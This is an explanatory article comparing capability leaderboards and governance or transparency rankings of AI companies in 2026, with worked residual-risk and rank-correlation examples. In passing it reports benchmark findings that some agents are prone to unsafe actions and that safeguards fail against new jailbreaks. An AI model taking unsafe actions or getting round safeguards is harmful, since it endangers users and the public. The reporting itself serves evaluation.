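# Capability rankings and governance-risk rankings of AI providers, and the bias in them

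## What capability rankings and governance-risk rankings measure

Capability rankings order artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or the models they build, by how well the models perform tasks such as writing software or answering physics questions. Governance rankings order companies by how well they manage risk, oversee their own decisions and disclose what they do. A company can rank high on one and low on the other. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI, the maker of the Grok models, seventh of nine companies, and its panel of outside experts gave xAI an F for safety practice. A month later, the company's newest model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behind only Anthropic's models, in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Such comparisons need dates because capability rankings change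 within weeks. In the week of 16–22 November, no xAI model was in the top ten of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, according to the table in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site.

### Providers, models and safety frameworks

A provider is a company that develops AI models and offers them to others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. The difference matters because test scores apply to models and governance grades to companies, while customers' accidents happen in systems.

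A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some capability rankings combine benchmarks into one number. For its October 2026 index, Artificial Analysis (2026) combined nine evaluations, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Arena instead has people vote in blind comparisons of models, so its scores reflect what users prefer. Both methods rank models, so ranking providers requires another rule, usually that each company is ranked by its best model. In Arena's November table, Google held the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder the fourth, which made Meta second by company.

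Governance rankings assess the company, largely from documents. The most important document is the safety framework, a provider's published policy for identifying, limiting and overseeing severe risks from its models. Companies also call it a "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", among other titles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) expects such a policy to set out the provider's risk management practices and justify the claim that they keep risk at an acceptable level. The trouble starts when readers treat a governance ranking as a governance-risk ranking, which orders providers by risk.

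### Three questions in one phrase

"Governance risk" can mean the quality of a provider's practices, the danger the provider poses to the public, or the risk a customer takes on by relying on the provider, and these matter to different people.

Governance rankings assess AI providers' practices. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, and its experts grade policies, testing, disclosure and the record of past incidents. Regulators ask about such practices when they check whether a safety framework meets the law, and campaigners ask about them when they press for stricter rules. Providers can use the answers to find gaps that a competitor has already closed.

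Danger to the public is mainly a concern for governments. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and both depend heavily on what a model can do and who can access it. The EU's AI Act likewise defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so it addresses capability first and conduct only afterwards.

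The customer's question comes from procurement and security teams, and from companies that build a provider's model into their own products. These customers worry about leaked data, legal liability, attacks on their own deployment, and a model that changes or disappears. A safety grade helps them only a little because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, a strong governance score does not show how a model will behave or resist attack in a specific deployment. Part of their risk is also legally unsettled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in its chapter on responsible AI, raises the question of whether the companies that develop AI systems or those that buy them should be responsible for harm.

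The three answers can differ widely for a single company, as they did for Anthropic in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, a C+. By the same organisation's account, Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The company with the best-graded practices therefore also held one of the most dangerous capabilities then known. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. Customers who had just moved work onto Fable 5 faced an interruption they could not have predicted from any grade for safety practice.

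### Inherent and residual risk

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for safeguards, from residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for them. In *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, a strong control lowers the residual risk but does not change the inherent classification. For example, a model that can write working cyberattacks still has that ability after a filter is added.

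The simplest way to relate the two is a multiplication:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness of safeguards)

*Belief at Risk* (2026) gives the same formula. In its example, human approval cuts an AI agent's unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so the control is 80% effective and a fifth of the original risk remains.

Suppose Provider A builds very capable, widely used models with an inherent risk of 80 on some agreed scale. Its safeguards are 50% effective, which leaves a risk of 80 × 0.5 = 40. Provider B builds weaker models with an inherent risk of 30, and its safeguards are only 10% effective, which leaves a risk of 30 × 0.9 = 27. A ranking of governance practices would place A above B, even though A poses the greater risk.

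A's safeguards remove 40 points of risk and B's remove 3, but A's would need to be about 66% effective to bring its risk down to B's level. Even if B abandoned its safeguards, A's would need to be 62.5% effective to match B's risk.

The formula also explains what a safety framework is for. Stelling and colleagues want each provider to state a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, and to pair two thresholds so that when a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching one. Suppose A's tolerance is 40, equal to its current risk. If its next model raises inherent risk from 80 to 100, its safeguards must improve from 50% to 60% to stay within that tolerance. If A leaves its safeguards unchanged, its risk rises above the tolerance. In practice, this calculation is hard to do because providers usually don't define a tolerance clearly. All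 twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining one.

The single percentage used so far is a simplification, because each safeguard works against some threats but not others. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) therefore gives every control a separate effectiveness against every threat. For instance, running an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) reduces the exposure to unexpected code execution, while limiting its memory reduces the exposure to data leaks. Suppose that A's inherent risk of 80 consists of 40 for cyberattacks and 40 for help with biological weapons, and that its safeguards stop 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The remaining risk is 4 + 36 = 40, the same total as before, but nearly all of it now comes from help with biological weapons. If the inherent risk were split 20 and 60 instead, the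 same safeguards would leave 2 + 54 = 56.

The multiplication formula is one of several. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) calculates residual risk by multiplying five factors (how often a threat occurs, how reachable and how exploitable the system is, how severe the harm would be and how far it could be amplified) and dividing the result by the strength of the controls, so no finite strength brings the risk to zero. The simpler formula gives zero risk when control strength is entered as 100%, which is a good reason to distrust that figure.

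The effectiveness of safeguards is the hardest figure to know. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) notes that filters trained on past jailbreaks (prompts that get round a safeguard) may fail against new ones, and that two capabilities can together create a risk that neither creates alone. Attackers also adapt to the controls they meet. *R-BED* defines the expected harm from misuse as the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds against the controls, times the severity of the result. The probability of an attempt changes as the system and its controls change, so an estimate holds only for the version and the attacking effort that the testers tried. *R-BED* recommends crediting only controls that have test evidence behind them, and recording an unknown residual risk as an upper bound or as unknown, never as zero.

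A governance grade such as a C+ cannot be converted into a figure such as "50% effective". Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a framework describes a process and cannot tell whether the process is any good. A provider could therefore earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two orders of the same items. For each item, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n items and no ties,

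Spearman's coefficient = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The result is +1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Values near 0 mean that knowing one order says little about the other. Both orders must run the same way, with rank 1 as the best. A third imaginary provider, C, with an inherent risk of 20 and safeguards 30% effective, makes a small example possible:

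| Provider | Residual risk | Rank by safeguards | Rank by low residual risk | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 27 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, and n(n² − 1) is 3 × 8 = 24, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The negative sign means that, for these three companies, the order of practices is a moderately misleading guide to danger.

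Three items are too few to prove anything, because they have only six possible orders and three of those give a coefficient of 0.5 or more. A result that looks like fair agreement would therefore turn up half the time by chance. Ranks also discard the distances between scores. In the Future of Life Institute's scores for July 2026, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) are one place apart, and so are Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). In the published letter grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are tied at D−, and the short formula is no longer exact when there are ties.

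### Bias, noise and value judgement

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which skews results in a consistent direction and does not shrink as the evidence grows. It differs from noise, which is random error, and from a value judgement that the ranker states openly.

Noise shrinks with more data, as Arena's November table shows. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 points, plus or minus 10, on about 4,300 votes. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,520, plus or minus 5, on about 27,000 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, with about 84,000 votes, had a margin of only 3. Given the margins for the two Gemini models, Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon may be luck.

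Collecting more votes does not remove bias from a capability ranking. In an analysis described by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that extra training data in Arena's style can raise a model's results on tests derived from Arena. If a provider has more of this data than its rivals, its rank partly reflects adaptation to the platform, and more votes would only estimate the inflated score more precisely. Governance rankings can also be biased. Raters who see only published frameworks may underrate a provider with sound internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate one that promises much but does little, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge of their own scores. Adding raters who read the same documents would not correct these errors. A bias distorts a ranking only when it affects some providers more than others, since an error that lowers every score by the same amount leaves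 the ranks unchanged.

Unlike a factual error, a value judgement cannot be corrected with facts. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four dimensions of risk management, which puts Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. Someone who thought the governance dimension half as important as each of the others would put OpenAI first, with about 33% to Anthropic's 32%. Neither order is an error, and because the weights and scores are public, readers can recalculate the results with their own weights. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, lets each expert decide how much each indicator counts and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a company's grade reflects the evidence and how much reflects the experts' priorities.

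Readers can also introduce bias by how they use a ranking. A ranking of providers' practices may be fair, but someone who uses it to judge danger will consistently underestimate the danger from providers like A, which have good safeguards but very capable models.

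## How capability rankings are built

Most of the capability rankings people quote use one of three methods. Arena turns votes into scores, Artificial Analysis averages a chosen set of benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI fits many benchmarks to a common scale. In November 2026, the three did not all rank the same company first.

### Votes turned into scores

In Arena's blind comparisons, visitors write the prompts themselves and may declare a tie. The simplest summary of their votes would be each model's share of wins, but that share depends on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each contestant one strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, which resembles that of chess ratings, and leaving ties aside,

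probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. With a 400-point lead, A should win 91%. In Arena's table for 16–22 November, seven points separate Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so the higher-scoring model should win 51% of the votes between them. Even if that lead is real, voters would hardly notice it.

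A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The method can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A scores 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes between the two.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the prediction holds only if the recorded battles are an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons links every model to every other, and preferences follow a single order. If voters prefer A to B for code, B to C for essays and C to A for jokes, one score per model cannot represent all three preferences.

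Google led Arena's main board in November, but Arena's separate boards for particular uses can have different leaders. On its board for agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping error bars, according to the software vendor Improvado.

### Private testing on Arena in 2025

Singh and colleagues examined two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let some providers test several unreleased variants of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten, the small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

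Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Each score reflects both the model's strength and some luck in the votes, and the highest score has usually benefited from good luck. The paper gives two figures for the gain in its simulation: about 100 points from ten variants in the summary of findings, and about 50 points from twenty in the main text.

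The estimates of a 100-point gain from ten variants and a 50-point gain from twenty cannot both be right, since more variants should bring a larger gain. If variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten should lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of twenty about 1.9. The first estimate then implies that two randomly chosen variants typically differ by about 73 points, and the second implies about 30. When the researchers entered two real variants of one model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference of 38. One pair is weak evidence, but it favours the smaller estimate because 38 is closer to 30 than to 73.

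The researchers also entered the same model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, a difference within their margins of error of about 20 points, but four other models ranked between them. A provider that could withhold the lower score would have gained four places by chance.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. More battles also give a provider more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena,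 and they disclosed this.

Arena's organisers disputed much of the paper in a public reply in 2025. They said that they publish a score only for the model a provider actually releases, and that the simulation wrongly treated a better variant's higher score as luck. They were more receptive to the criticism of sampling and said they would write a new algorithm for choosing which models to compare. Their argument is persuasive when variants differ in quality, because the public then gets the better model. It doesn't account for the result for the two identical copies, whose scores differed only by chance. The audit ended in April 2025, so its figures don't measure how much private testing affects Arena's tables in late 2026.

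### An average of chosen benchmarks

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and combines the results in a weighted average. The table shows the nine parts of version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The weights and task counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the leaders are as of the version's launch on 27 October 2026.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks | Private | Leader in October |
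|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% | 91 | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 5% | 657 | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 5% | 100 | No | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source code | 15% | 132 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
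| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typed commands | 10% | 66 | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific workflows | 15% | 70 | No | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| CritPt v2, hard part | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | Yes | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing any | 15% | 3,000 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
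| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | No | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |

Five companies each led at least one test, so the weights largely determine who ranks first overall. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus led on FrontierCode by 46% to 42%, and Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science by 63% to 59%. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus would have gained 0.15 × (59 − 46), or about 2 points, and Astra 0.15 × (63 − 42), or about 3, roughly enough to cancel Opus's one-point lead.

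Some leads also rest on very few tasks. On a 70-task test, a lead of four percentage points is about three tasks. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench-Science three times per model, which reduces the effect of luck in each attempt, but a different set of 70 tasks might still have favoured another model.

By 17 November new releases had changed the order. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The announcements give no margins of error for these scores. Opus 5.5 had moved from 58 to 59 in three weeks, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

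Changes to the index can affect a ranking more than changes to the models. In September, many comparisons reported that Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* pointed out that those figures came from an old version of the index, and that the two models were tied at 53 on the current one.

### A common scale fitted across benchmarks

An average works only if every model takes the same tests. Older models have rarely taken the newest ones, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, describes the method, which uses a curve of this form:

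expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an s of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50%, one at 170 should score 73%, and one at 180 should score 88%. The formula is close to Bradley-Terry, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with them.

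The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. The fitted scores of leading models rose steadily over time even though the method uses no release dates, which is some evidence that the scale measures something real.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each score. Among models released by the end of July 2026, the top four were these:

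| Model | Provider | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

All four scores lie within 1.5 points of one another, and each interval is about six points wide, so these figures give no good reason to rank either company above the other.

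Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon afterwards, scored about the same.

Epoch changed its statistical method that month so that it could state the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, although only about three points separated Astra and Fable. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when their order is fairly certain. This is probably because some errors affect both models' scores in the same way. If Epoch overestimates a benchmark's difficulty,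 it overrates every model that took it, and the difference between any two of them hardly changes.

Perfect scores cause a separate problem because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Whoever builds the ranking has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the benchmark in the example above, 99% corresponds to a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to one 69 points above it. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of the choice of replacement score, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still affects the results.

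### Different measures, different leaders

Capability measures agree closely over a wide range of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from other benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. That correlation mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as a 2026 model against one from 2024. It is of little use for ranking the top three or four companies, which is usually what a buyer or journalist wants to know.

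Epoch's own studies show that two models can compare very differently on the ECI and on real work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their work, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. People graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues, and no model met it. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, even though Astra was three points ahead on the ECI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the ECI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

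Readers should treat the 17-point gap with some care, because it amounts to slightly less than two of the 11 tasks, and the tasks suit one employer. But there are reasons to expect such gaps. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards the tests. In the October round, the strongest models did well on defined tasks such as coding but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

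SemiAnalysis, a research firm, got yet another order from GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite weak software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model topped the ECI with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks alone. A company that mainly writes software would therefore have had good reason to rank Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra.

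### Settings, costs and the best-model rule

Many models now let the user choose how much computation to spend on an answer, a setting usually called reasoning effort. In October, Anthropic's leading model, Opus 5.5, scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum. The company's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36 at maximum, one point above Opus 5.5 at low effort. Headline rankings normally use maximum effort, which many customers will never pay for. Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum, while Fable 5.2 at maximum costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes.

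A price limit can change which model ranks first. A limit of $5 per task would have removed the top two entries from the October index, including GPT-6 Astra, which cost $6.24. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at $1.27 per task, would have remained.

The harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and gives it tools, can matter even more. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with a neutral one. If a table compares one company's score from its own harness with a rival's from a neutral one, the difference reflects the harnesses as well as the models.

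Contamination occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, so a good score partly reflects memory. To limit this, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in September, and they now make up 60% of its index. But a company that runs its model on its own servers still receives the private questions whenever someone tests it, even if it never sees the answers. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Epoch was able to grade four in October and judged three of them flawed.

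Ranking companies by their best model adds another distortion. Among models released by the end of July 2026, Anthropic led the ECI by best model, with Fable 5 at 162.5 to OpenAI's 161.7. OpenAI led by third-best model, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 158.9 to Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7. Both gaps are within the margin of error, but the second comparison may be more useful to a customer who needs a range of models. The best-model rule also slightly favours companies that release many models, because each release is another chance at a lucky score, as each private test was on Arena. It also ignores whether a model is available, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

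### What the scores leave out

A few of these tests touch on conduct. AutomationBench gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail, AA-Omniscience penalises invented answers, and GDPx includes tasks in AI alignment. But these tests, like dedicated safety benchmarks, measure only how a model behaves under test. Two companies offering the same model would get the same capability score even if only one of them tested it for dangerous abilities before release, let its safety staff stop a launch, protected employees who reported problems and told the authorities about serious incidents.

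## How far the two kinds of ranking disagree

Capability and governance rankings agree moderately, at least for the companies with the best-known models. For six companies that appear in both a capability ranking from March 2026 and a governance ranking from July 2026, the rank correlation is 0.60, and xAI accounts for most of the disagreement. The result differs when companies are ranked by transparency, especially when the ranking includes companies that are not at the frontier.

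### Six companies in two orders

Stanford HAI took the capability scores from Arena, using each company's best model. The governance scores are the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

| Company | Arena score, March | Rank | Safety index score, July | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
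| xAI | 1,495 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 1,494 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 4 | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba (Cloud) | 1,449 | 5 | 0.87 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 6 | 0.47 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, and n(n² − 1) is 6 × 35 = 210, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60.

xAI led Google by a single Arena point, which means that its model should win about 50.1% of the votes between the two. If they swapped places, the squared differences would add up to 10 and the coefficient would rise to 0.71. Leaving xAI out altogether raises it to 0.90, because the other five companies then differ only in the order of Google and OpenAI.

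Six companies are too few to establish a general rule. Of the 720 ways to order them, 87 give a coefficient of 0.60 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is −0.4 to +0.95. Still, xAI had the second-best model and the second-worst governance score of the six, so a buyer can't assume that a company with excellent models also manages risk well.

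The sample also consists almost entirely of companies with strong models, because the Future of Life Institute chose them partly by their Arena ranks on 11 April. The coefficient is therefore little evidence about the many companies that build weaker models. The top four in the table are only 22 Arena points apart, so small changes in score can reorder them.

Adding the other three companies in the index (Z.ai at 1,454 on Arena, Mistral at 1,416 and Meta at 1,335) lowers the coefficient to 0.53. Meta and xAI account for nearly all of the disagreement. Meta ranked last of the nine on Arena but fourth on governance, and xAI ranked second on Arena but seventh on governance. The coefficient for the other seven companies is 0.96.

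The coefficient also depends on which capability ranking is used. In November, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in users' votes. If a benchmark in March had put OpenAI second among the six and left the others in the same order, the coefficient would have been 0.83.

The correlation between the two kinds of ranking can stay almost the same even when companies' positions change a lot. For the week of 9–15 November, 凤凰网 gives Arena scores of 1,526 for Google, 1,511 for Meta, 1,507 for Anthropic, 1,484 for Alibaba and 1,482 for Z.ai. Among these five companies, the correlation with the July governance scores fell only slightly, from 0.70 in March to 0.60 in November. Over the same period, Meta climbed from fifth of the five to second in capability, and Anthropic slipped from first to third.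 The largest mismatch was Meta in March and Anthropic in November, and in both cases the company's governance rank was better than its capability rank.

### Transparency produces another order

The safety index mixes many kinds of evidence, while a narrower governance ranking measures only what companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data or publishes its policy on whistleblowers. Each company's score is the number of indicators it meets.

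| Company | Score | Main customers | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | No |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Yes |
| Google | 41 | Both | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | No |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | No |
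| Mistral | 18 | Both | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Both | No |

Eight of these companies also have Arena scores from March 2026, and for them the correlation between capability and transparency is 0.38. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are not among the eight. If their models are weaker than those of all eight, which is plausible since none of the three competes at the frontier, adding them would turn the correlation negative, to about −0.45. The dates don't match well, because Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, but correcting the dates would not remove the change of sign, which comes from the choice of companies. Someone who studies only the frontier could conclude that capable companies are somewhat more open, and someone who studies the wider industry that they are more secretive. Stanford HAI takes the second view in its *AI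 Index*, counting the most capable models among the least transparent.

The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, ranked in the middle, at fourth to seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They also considered whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but knew of no evidence that it does.

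This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. xAI is also a major company, and it tied for last place. DeepSeek, which doesn't belong to the Forum, ranks between two members. The members also differ in their practices despite their similar totals. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70.

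### Why the orders differ

Part of the gap exists because a capability ranking measures a model and a governance ranking measures a company. A company can release a much better model in a day, but it takes longer to set up an audit or hire a safety team. This fits Meta's rise on Arena, where its best score went from 1,335 to 1,511 in eight months. The way the company runs itself could not plausibly have changed nearly as much in that time.

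The gap remains when researchers measure both qualities in the same models, so this cannot be the whole explanation. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone AI agents are to unsafe actions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their Arena scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high Arena scores, but Gemini was among the models most prone to unsafe actions and Claude was much less so. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built on human rights scenarios, found a similar gap between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

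Safety results differ by company even when the tests are of individual models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 41 models from 12 developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged near zero, but models of similar capability from different developers differed in safety. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on misalignment and more than half on resistance to jailbreaks. These figures depend on which models the study included, but they suggest that something about how a company works affects the safety of its models in ways that capability scores don't measure.

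Companies' fear of lawsuits and rivals is a second reason for the gap, and it mainly explains what they don't disclose. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage disclosure about training data, that companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that publishing a model's risks could invite legal claims from customers the model harms. Anthropic, which settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited trade secrets and the danger of reverse engineering. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

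The scores partly fit this explanation. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, while IBM satisfied all of them, perhaps because it has fewer secrets that a frontier rival would want. But fear of revealing secrets to rivals cannot explain why Anthropic scored 46 and xAI 14. Both disclosed almost nothing about inputs, so at least 29 of the 32 points between them come from other subjects, such as risk testing, rules of use and monitoring after release. Secrecy is not the only reason for xAI's low score in the safety index, since the reviewers also criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

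Business customers give AI companies an incentive to disclose. A firm that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and test results before it signs. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two consumer companies. Demand from business customers is the best explanation for why IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead on transparency but not on capability.

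The idea that selling to businesses makes companies more transparent has two problems. Amazon sells to businesses but scored only 39, below Anthropic and Google. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. Business customers can often get documents privately, under contract, and a supplier that satisfies them this way gains nothing in a public ranking. The averages may also partly reflect effort, since all four business-focused companies prepared their own reports for the index.

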